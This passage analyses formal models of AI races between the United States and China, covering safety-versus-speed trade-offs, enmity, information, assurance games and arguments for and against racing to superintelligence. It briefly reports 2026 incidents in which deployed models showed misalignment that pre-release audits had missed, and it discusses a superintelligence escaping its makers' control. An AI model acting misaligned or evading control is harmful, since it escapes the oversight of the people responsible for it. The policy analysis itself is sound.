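In the worked example, each government knows how much harm its release will do at home. Suppose instead that *h* is equally likely to be 2 or 8, and leave the rival aside. Releasing now is worth 1 on average, because the gain is 6 and the expected harm is 5. A country that waits to learn *h* can release only if it is 2, which yields 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. Waiting is therefore better if the delay reduces the payoff by less than 1. If withdrawing a system were easy and undid the harm, though, the country could release at once and withdraw the system if *h* turned out to be 8.

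Acemoglu and Lensman develop this idea in an economic model. Each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the model calls a "disaster". In a disaster, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how advanced that technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come, so a hypothetical planner seeking the best result for society lets more sectors adopt the technology over time.

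The planner allows a sector to switch when the extra output outweighs the expected loss:

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − α)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)]

*Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ how much damage it would do there. μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ the rate at which it would arrive if it were coming, η the chance that the sector couldn't switch back, and ρ the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The planner has a reason to wait only because some sectors might be unable to switch back. If every sector could, η and the right-hand side would be 0, and the planner would allow the new technology as soon as it was more productive.

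In their numerical example, the chance of disaster starts at 20 percent, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The damage would be between one and five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60.

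There are two reasons for a better technology to spread more slowly when the damage it could do would exceed what it produces. Its capacity for damage grows with its quality, and when its benefits grow quickly, most of their value lies far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little of the total. If the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

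The 40-year figure also depends on how soon a disaster would arrive. In the example, 20 years without one lower its probability only from 20 percent to about 8 percent. If a disaster took 2 years on average to arrive instead of 20, with everything else unchanged, the formula would give full adoption after about 12 years. The model is better evidence for gradual adoption than for any particular timetable, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the numbers are.

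They also find that private companies adopt the technology too soon because the companies bear only part of the damage. They propose remedies such as taxing its use and temporarily banning it in the sectors where it could do the most harm. For example, a government could keep a new model out of power stations while letting advertising agencies use it. This would slow deployment in a few places without stopping the country's laboratories from building better models.

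Acemoglu and Lensman's model has a single economy with no rival. A planner who waits loses only some output, whereas a government in a race might also lose customers or military power. The model therefore gives a good reason not to rush when most of the harm would fall at home, but it does not show that a country should wait while its rival goes ahead.

### Uneven costs, shared benefits and the price of delay

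Harm that crosses borders may not affect both countries equally. In the dilemma, suppose that an American release lowers China's payoff by 5 but a Chinese release lowers the United States' payoff by only 1, perhaps because American computer networks are better defended. If both release, China ends up at −1 and the United States at 3. The United States would then prefer the race to mutual restraint, so China would have to offer it something in return for stopping. A third country with no frontier developers would gain nothing and, if it were as exposed as China, would lose 5 from each release. It would gain the most from restraint but could not offer to hold back a release of its own in exchange.

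Benefits such as new medicines, cheaper software and published research also cross borders. If each release in the original dilemma also gave the rival a benefit of 2, both countries would finish at 1 instead of −1, and the race would be good for both. Critics who count the harm that spreads abroad have to count these benefits as well, but only the part that early release adds. If a cancer drug would have reached foreign patients a month later anyway, the benefit to them of early release is getting it a month sooner.

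A month's delay matters a great deal to some patients. An Oman Observer article objects that a pause "would only delay such benefits", though it accepts that one may be advisable if the fears behind it rest on more than speculation. Suppose an AI system would save 1,000 lives a month. A two-week delay would mean about 500 more deaths and a six-month delay 6,000, so the longer delay would have to prevent much more harm to be worthwhile. Acemoglu and Lensman's point that short delays do little harm does not answer this objection, because their model has a single household that lives forever, whereas real patients may die while they wait.

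The other objection to waiting is that people often discover a technology's faults by using it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate regardless of how many sectors adopt the technology, but they acknowledge that society might learn more from early use, which could justify trials in a few sectors. The events of 2026 give this objection some support. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as its models showed in the incidents. It learned about the problem from the models' behavior on the live internet.

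Still, nobody needed a wide release to find these faults, and Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of the experiment. A developer can learn a lot by giving a model to a limited group of users and keeping the ability to shut it off. A developer that publishes the model's parameters will probably hear about more faults, but it can't fix the copies other people already have.

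## How rivalry lowers safety in formal models

In the examples so far, each country could either release an AI system early or wait. Developers also decide how careful to be, and researchers have built mathematical models of how a rival affects that decision. These models show what follows from a set of assumptions, and the results are sometimes unexpected. They cannot show how dangerous AI is, because the researchers choose the numbers.

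### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

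A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe AI would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, since it has to make up the gap by taking fewer precautions. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what that outcome is worth to the second team. The second team will therefore accept defeat as long as

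*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule. For a lead of 0.2, it has these results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The leader is equally skilled and equally far ahead in every row. The second team never wins, but the threat of losing to it keeps the leader's safety low. In the last row, that threat disappears because the second team cares too little about losing to take the extra risk.

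The enmity in this formula is that of the trailing team. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, so their paper doesn't need to specify whose counts, but the distinction matters for the United States and China. If an American developer is ahead, how much safety it can maintain and still win depends on how bad Beijing thinks an American victory would be.

### Whether rivals should know where they stand

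The paper also works out the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. A larger μ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. Applying the paper's formulas to four cases gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
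| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or ruin a victory it would have had anyway. The paper's abstract adds that the danger increases the more the teams know. The second row is an exception, which the paper acknowledges can happen when enmity is low. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks. If capabilities are public, a weak team that is far behind has no reason to cut corners, and the danger comes from close races.

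More teams usually mean more risk, because the gap between the top two tends to be smaller. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capabilities. In that case, the winner of a larger field is more likely to be skilled enough not to take risks. With μ at 10 and enmity at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent.

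In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88 percent chance when *m* is 10. As *m* increases without limit, the leader's safety approaches the level given by the Δ/*e* rule.

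Decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also affects whether secrecy is safer than public knowledge of capabilities. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main numerical example, which sets enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous only when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6. *Racing to the Precipice* in effect sets *m* at infinity, so its warning about information looks like a special case.

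Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated how many intercontinental missiles they had, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans hurried to build more. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows that a country can rush because it wrongly thinks it is behind. It is weaker evidence about safety, because building more missiles isn't the same as taking fewer precautions with each one.

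Both models leave out agreements, which give states another reason to want information. A government can't rely on a rival's promise to slow down if it doesn't know what the rival is doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose their speed under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Secrecy might therefore calm a race when nobody expects an agreement but still be a poor choice for governments trying to reach one.

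### What zero-sum talk changes

The claim that winning is everything implies an enmity close to 1. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If people in the second-placed country believe this, they have little reason to prefer a safe win by the leader to a disaster, and the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think enmity can be high either because the states are already rivals or because the technology adds so much power that losing the race would endanger the loser. They presume that the United States would not have taken the same risks to build the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. The zero-sum description of AI draws on both reasons by presenting China and the United States as enemies and lasting dominance as the prize.

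Race talk can also make the lead look smaller. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". With enmity at 0.5, cutting the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 percent. Talk of rapid and certain progress has a similar effect if it makes governments overestimate how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against giving in to such hype when it has little basis.

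None of these models includes speech, so the assumption that zero-sum talk raises enmity is reasonable but needs evidence from outside the model. Higher enmity may also make no difference to safety in some cases. If the lead is 0.2, for example, raising enmity from 0.05 to 0.15 leaves the leader completely safe. A government may also have good reasons to dread its rival's victory. The model would still imply that this dread makes the race more dangerous, but not that it is mistaken.

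*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes rivalry in each country's payoff. A country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a positive "rivalry coefficient". Safety work slows capability growth, so each country does the minimum. But a country would do the same if the coefficient were zero, because slower growth would still lower its payoff. The result depends on leaving the harm from unsafe AI out of the payoff. If the payoff included a large enough harm, a country might choose more safety even with a high rivalry coefficient.

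### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers to do what it expects the other to do, whether that is racing or showing restraint.

Fear of coming second can turn a game in which early release is always a mistake into an assurance game. In the earlier example, when an early release brought a country a gain of 6 and a harm of 8 at home, the country did better to hold back whatever its rival did. The rival's release caused it a harm of 5. Now suppose a country also loses something if it holds back while its rival releases, perhaps because the rival wins its customers or gains military power.

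| Who releases early | Payoff with no such loss | Payoff with a loss of 4 | Payoff with a loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this country | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Only its rival | −5 | −9 | −15 |
| Both countries | −7 | −7 | −7 |

If the loss is 4, a country that expects its rival to hold back should also hold back, because it gets 0 instead of −2. If it expects its rival to release, it should also release, because it gets −7 instead of −9.

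A government usually isn't sure what its rival will do. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back saves the country 2, the difference between the harm of 8 and the gain of 6, but the country loses 4 if the rival releases. Holding back is therefore at least as good as releasing when 2 ≥ 4(1 − *p*), or when *p* is at least 50 percent. If the government thinks it would lose 10 instead of 4, the condition becomes 2 ≥ 10(1 − *p*), and *p* must be at least 80 percent. The harm of 5 from the rival's release doesn't affect either threshold, because the country suffers that harm whether or not it holds back.

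Two governments that each see a 70 percent chance of restraint by the other would both wait if they thought the loss was 4. If they came to think it was 10, both would release, even if the technology had not changed, and each would get −7 instead of 0. A government that knows its rival has become more afraid also has less reason to expect restraint, which makes the problem worse.

In an assurance game, a reliable way to check what the other side is doing may be enough to prevent a race. It isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where a government that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains by racing. In that case, an agreement also needs penalties for breaking it or some other change to the payoffs.

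People disagree about which game the AI race resembles. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The same race can be either, depending on how dangerous it is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game between two companies, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes its rules. In each round, safe work moves a company forward by 1 and unsafe work by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Afterwards, a company that has worked unsafely may lose everything it earned, including the prize, and more unsafe rounds make this more likely.

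If both companies always work safely, each expects to earn 59. If *p* is now the chance that a company which always works unsafely loses everything, two such companies expect 68(1 − *p*) each. An unsafe company facing a safe one expects 121.6(1 − *p*), and the safe one gets 5.4. When these are the only two strategies, there are four possibilities:

| Risk of losing everything | Result |
|---|---|
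| Below about 13% | Each company prefers unsafe work, and both do better that way |
| About 13% to 51% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| About 51% to 92% | Assurance game |
| Above about 92% | Each company prefers safe work whatever the other does |

In this game, mutual safety can last without help only if the risk of disaster for a company is above 50%. That threshold is high because the game assumes a large prize and fast unsafe work, so it is not an estimate for AI. But two people who agree completely about how rivalry works can still disagree about which game applies, because one of them expects disaster to be more likely.

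### RAND's model and other recent work

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to governments. In their model, two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline speed and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff *A*, while the other receives *B* for adopting the technology later. AGI is riskier if the country that develops it has accelerated.

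As an invented example, let *A* be 10 and *B* be 2, and suppose that countries moving at the same speed each have an even chance of being first, while a country that accelerates alone has an 80 percent chance. If AGI from an accelerated programme reduces both countries' payoffs by 2, each expects 6 when neither accelerates and 4 when both do. A country that accelerates alone expects 6.8 and its rival expects 2, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the reduction is 4 instead, a country that accelerates alone expects only 5.2. Each country would then rather stay at the baseline speed if its rival does, but would still accelerate if its rival did.

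This fits the report's main result, that countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risks. When the perceived risks are larger, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries share an understanding of the global risks and have some way to coordinate.

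Cooperation in their model means building AGI at the baseline speed. Since one country is certain to build it, the model can't show whether both would be better off without it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) comes closer to that question. Its two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and it calculates how harmful a bad outcome must be for each choice to be in a state's own interest. A prediction of restraint could therefore mean building at the baseline speed in the first paper and pausing in the second.

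They also differ from another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), about what restraint would replace. In Root's first model, the US and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but the countries end up sabotaging each other. He then adds AI "wonder weapons", repeated decisions and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries.

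The result for repeated decisions is surprising, since repetition often helps people cooperate. A shop that cheats a customer, for example, loses that customer's future business. Repetition helps only if the injured side can respond later, so it protects much less in a race that one side might win for good. Whether it helps in AI probably depends on whether any single advance could end the contest.

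*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race with no single deciding moment. It considers Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In the model, two firms advance their capabilities while the level society can handle safely also rises at a steady rate. When the firms are equally advanced, both pause if they are only slightly beyond the safe level and race if they are far beyond it. Presumably a short wait is worth the lost profit but a long one isn't. If so, a pause is easiest to agree on early, before the danger looks most serious.

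In that model, faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all make a slower pace more likely. But racing can be an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can. So funding safety research would help, though it might not stop the race on its own. The players are profit-seeking firms, and the paper suggests only that its results might also apply to the United States and China.

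The models also differ on whether a large lead makes a race safer. In *Racing to the Precipice*, it always does when capabilities are public. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states would deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If enmity is only moderate, the state that is behind waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this kind of model, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. With high enmity, the state that is behind may take a risk it would otherwise refuse.

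In the experiment with the two companies, falling behind drove unsafe development, which gives this some support. Participants in a short game don't have a country to protect, so their behaviour is weak evidence about governments. Still, a government that tries to make a race safe by pulling far ahead of a hostile rival should consider what the rival will do when it sees it is losing.

### When a safety rule helps

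Almost all of these models make safety look good for the group because they assign no value to having AI sooner. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assigns speed a value and finds that regulation sometimes does harm. Its simulated developers race in pairs for a prize and, over time, copy the behaviour of those who do well. Unsafe developers work *u* times as fast as safe ones but lose all their winnings with probability *p*.

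When the prize is near, it matters much more than income earned along the way. Two unsafe developers reach it *u* times as fast as two safe ones but lose it with probability *p*. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe if *u*(1 − *p*) < 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*u*. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the threshold for *p* is about 33 percent.

Unsafe behaviour spreads well beyond that point. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe opponent, while two developers of the same kind split it equally. With equal numbers of both kinds of opponent, unsafe developers win three times as much as safe ones before allowing for speed and risk. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*u*), which is 78 percent in the same example.

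A safety rule is useful between 33 and 78 percent, where developers would be better off behaving safely but don't. Above 78 percent they behave safely without a rule, and below 33 percent a rule makes them worse off by slowing them down. More competitors extend this range, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

If the prize is many rounds away, the income from each round matters more and safe behaviour spreads more easily. Han and colleagues find that developers can even be too cautious, and would then do better with less monitoring and more risk. Supporters of speed could reasonably cite this result against heavy rules for AI systems whose failures mostly hurt their developers.

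The model is a poor guide to rules against catastrophe, because developers in it can lose no more than their winnings in an accident. Han and colleagues say their results for short races remain the same if the participants share the setback. But harm to the public can be much larger than any company's prize. Suppose a disaster also did the public harm worth ten times the prize. Including that harm lowers the 33 percent threshold to about 3 percent, so a rule that looked harmful at a risk of 10 percent would be worthwhile.

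### What the models leave out

The percentages in these models are useful for comparing one set of assumptions with another, but the 80 percent in the first table is not a forecast. Nobody has measured the enmity between the United States and China on a scale from 0 to 1, or knows how much a six-month lead would improve safety.

The scoring rule also overstates how much some precautions reduce performance. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. both assume that each added unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount. But some precautions, such as the stronger containment that OpenAI's hacking tests needed, may save a developer time by preventing an emergency. The models are more relevant to precautions that slow a developer down and mostly protect other people.

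Most of the international models also treat each country as a single player with one set of goals, but in the United States the president and the companies want different things. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates three reasons a developer might hurry: the contest for the prize, the fact that much of the danger falls on other people, and impatience, which would affect even a developer with no rivals.

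American companies also race one another. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety depends on the gap to the next team, whichever country that team is in. Suppose an American company is 0.2 ahead of its closest Chinese rival but only 0.05 ahead of another American company, and both rivals have an enmity of 0.5. The leader's safety level is then only 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90 percent. An agreement that took the Chinese company out of the race would not change that, but a domestic rule that kept the American rival from winning by skimping on safety would let the leader raise its safety to 0.4.

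Armstrong and colleagues did not study unequal enmities, but their reasoning extends easily to them. If the second American company cared much less about losing, with an enmity of 0.1, it would allow the leader a safety level of 0.5. The Chinese company would still allow only 0.4, so competition with China would again set the limit.

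## The case for and against racing to superintelligence

Racing makes the most sense if the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting dominance over its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that such a prize gives the race a clear finish line. It also makes losing much worse, because a dominated country may never get the chance to catch up, as it could in an ordinary competition.

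### Why a lead might be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In the essay on China, "The Free World Must Prevail", he imagines superintelligence as billions of automated scientists and engineers who compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of what a technological lead can do. Iraq's army was about as large as the American-led coalition's and had time to dig in, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

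If a century of progress takes ten years, each year of lead equals ten years of technology. A country would then need to be two or three years ahead to match the coalition's advantage, and a six-month lead would equal only five years of technology. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could still be decisive, but only if AI improves itself much faster than this pace.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear arsenals too, by locating submarines and mobile launchers, sabotaging them with tiny drones, and building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Much of this would require factories as well as designs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons. A country with brilliant designs but few robots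 might need years to build the weapons, giving its rival time to respond.

Aschenbrenner expected China to start racing once its leaders understood what was at stake, and then to build power plants faster than the United States and steal American algorithms. He feared that a Chinese victory would be permanent because an army and police force of obedient robots would never join the kinds of coups and popular revolts that have ended past dictatorships.

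### Spending a lead on safety

Unlike many supporters of speed, Aschenbrenner thinks that losing control of superintelligence is a serious danger, and he gives it as a reason to race. He says developers might need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving AI, to make sure they can still control it. A country far enough ahead could do that without losing its lead. He thinks that a two-year lead instead of a two-month one "could easily make all the difference".

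Suppose the necessary safety work takes six months, the leader stops improving its AI during that time, and its rival does not slow down.

| Leader's head start | Safety work done before the rival catches up | Position after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | One third | Rival 4 months ahead |
| 4 months | Two thirds | Rival 2 months ahead |
| 6 months | All of it | Level |
| 24 months | All of it | Leader 18 months ahead |

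With a four-month lead, the leader must either stop its safety work early or let its rival overtake it. If it splits its effort equally between safety and capabilities, its lead shrinks half as fast and lasts eight months, but it still completes only four months' worth of safety work. If America is six to nine months ahead, as David Sacks estimates, a six-month delay would leave it with a lead of three months at most.

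The table supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a long lead is safer than a short one if both countries are racing, but it doesn't show that a country should start a race to get one, because racing also leaves less time for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Suppose researchers would have had 12 months with the last generation they could reliably control, and a race cuts this to six. If racing adds four months to the lead and the leader spends all four on safety, its researchers get ten months, two fewer than without the race.

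The leader also has to choose to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes Washington would treat a safety regime as an important goal, and they see little concern in the Trump administration about controlling superintelligence. A government that has said for years that every month counts may find it hard to give up six months when it is about to win.

Aschenbrenner argues that after winning the race, the United States would enforce safety rules on everyone else, much as it helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology in return for their promise not to build bombs. He considers a treaty before then "fanciful" because either side could break it and win. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then to intimidate China into accepting its rules or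 disarm it without unacceptable harm.

### Amodei's change of emphasis

Dario Amodei made a related proposal in October 2024 for an "entente" of democracies to lead in AI. Katzke and Futerman quote his hope that the coalition would "use AI to achieve robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. They note that such language gives China and Russia a clear reason to fear for their security.

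By January 2026 Amodei was putting more weight on caution. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports that he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, using chip controls, safety research and transparency rules. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a day to say hello. By September he was calling for AI developers to slow down.

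These positions are more compatible than they seem, because chip controls could lengthen a coalition's lead and give it time to work on safety. But a slower American pace would use up some of that lead, and a coalition that wants overwhelming military superiority may be reluctant to give up any of it.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman begin by granting the assumptions that make racing attractive. They then argue that the same assumptions make it dangerous for the country that races. Their argument has five premises:

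1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.
2. States know this and care most about their own survival.
3. A state that sees a rival nearing superintelligence therefore has reason to attack the project.
4. If the project succeeds, its makers may lose control of a system that can defeat any army, and hurrying makes this more likely.
5. If they keep control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions too.

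They conclude that a race threatens the national security of every state in it, including the winner.

A state could avoid the attack in the third premise in three ways, but each has a problem. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then they wouldn't be racing and there would be no need to beat them. It might keep the project secret, but that would be difficult because the project needs enormous data centres and a lot of electricity. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be very close and nobody would have time for safety. Espionage doesn't prevent the attack either, because the American lead disappears if China can steal the American system, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

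The fourth premise depends on how an advantage becomes decisive. If AI improves gradually, other states can keep up with the leader or stop it before it is too late. Katzke and Futerman therefore think a decisive advantage is more likely to come from a sudden leap in ability. That would leave researchers very little time to adapt their control methods to a much more capable system.

The fifth premise is that racing could threaten American democracy, even though its supporters say it would defend democracy. An American company, project leader or security agency that controlled a decisive weapon could stage a coup far more easily. A race increases this risk because it encourages secrecy, which keeps legislators and the public from finding out who controls the system and what rules it follows.

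The argument gives strong reasons to fear a race, but it doesn't show that one country should stay out of it alone. A decisive advantage makes both winning and losing more dangerous. In the paper's example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States will therefore build it. Restraint becomes the better choice only if the chance that China builds it falls below 10 percent.

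### Trust, and rulers who want to win

Katzke and Futerman therefore need a way to make restraint mutual. They call the situation a trust dilemma, or assurance game, because they think each state would rather have mutual restraint than win alone. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

On these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees a chance of about 11 percent or more that its rival will too. This supports their claim that an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect. But the threshold is low largely because winning alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, the threshold would be 50 percent.

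If winning alone were worth 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would be enough to prevent a race. Katzke and Futerman avoid this result by assuming that states want security more than conquest. That may be true of most citizens, but their leaders would make the decision. The concentration of power that makes victory dangerous for Americans might appeal to an ambitious president, and the same goes for a Chinese leader, so a race could be worth 2 to the public and 12 to the ruler.

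Rulers also have reasons for caution, since war or an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten them along with everyone else, and the people who built the system might keep its power for themselves. Still, the objection is serious because it doesn't require anyone to be irrational or badly informed. If it is right, better information about a rival will not prevent a race unless there is also some limit on what rulers can do with a victory.

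### Whether the winner would really dominate

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would let a country dominate its rivals. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country using the AI of 2025, but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. If capability came in numbered levels, the leader might have to reach level 30 while its rival was still at level 15 to dominate it, and reaching level 16 first would not be enough.

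A lead that large would be hard to keep because a state that falls behind can steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where only level five is enough to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also think security against a superpower is implausible. They add that removing Chinese researchers from American companies would drive away a large share of the people who make those companies successful.

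An intelligence explosion might produce a large lead before anyone could steal it. But if the leader lost control of its AI along the way, no country would have a decisive strategic advantage.

Winning the race would still be dangerous even if the winning country solved the technical problem of making a superintelligence do what its makers want. Whoever controls it might misuse it, and rivals might go to war to stop it. A rapid series of disruptions could wear down institutions until they collapse, and people could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they no longer govern themselves.

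Racing also makes much of the work on that technical problem less useful. A test that shows an AI system is dangerous helps only if the developer can stop, and a developer under pressure from a rival may feel unable to. This weakens the argument that racing is acceptable because better AI will speed up safety research, since some of that research produces warnings that a racing developer would have trouble acting on.

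Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case in a table of payoffs for each country:

| This country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

They say racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the one that is better whatever the rival does. That is true in the strict sense, because racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back. But in this table racing is better if the rival races, so a country that couldn't influence its rival and had any doubt that the rival would hold back should race.

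Their conclusion also relies on the claim that a country can make its rival less likely to race by holding back. With these payoffs, restraint is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that the rival races by more than a third. For example, if China would race with 90 percent probability after the United States did, American restraint would have to bring that below 60 percent. The table doesn't show whether China would respond that way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also acknowledge that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance. If that pushed the payoff below 0 when both countries race, holding back would never be worse than racing.

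### War without a winner

Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of a race into three: the United States could lose it, the race could lead to war, and people could lose control of AI altogether. Politicians' talk of winning makes the first danger easy to overlook. If China is not yet trying to reach superintelligence, provoking it to try would start a race that the United States might lose.

In their account, a war could start without anyone having built superintelligence. Governments can count missiles and planes, but they can't easily measure a rival's AI, so both sides may enter a crisis expecting to win. One side may not know that hackers have already broken into its systems. AI could also leave less time for decisions, or tempt a weaker nuclear power to automate its launch orders. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status was a possible cause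 of war well before the AI race.

Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about a deliberate attack to stop a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, they may not be able to destroy the whole project, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons. Citing a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity. They think the risk would be greater if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, since the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

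If preventive attack is unlikely, the third premise of the Manhattan Trap is weaker and racing is safer than Katzke and Futerman suggest. But the disbelief that would keep leaders from attacking could also keep them from guarding against loss of control, so the overall danger might not fall much.

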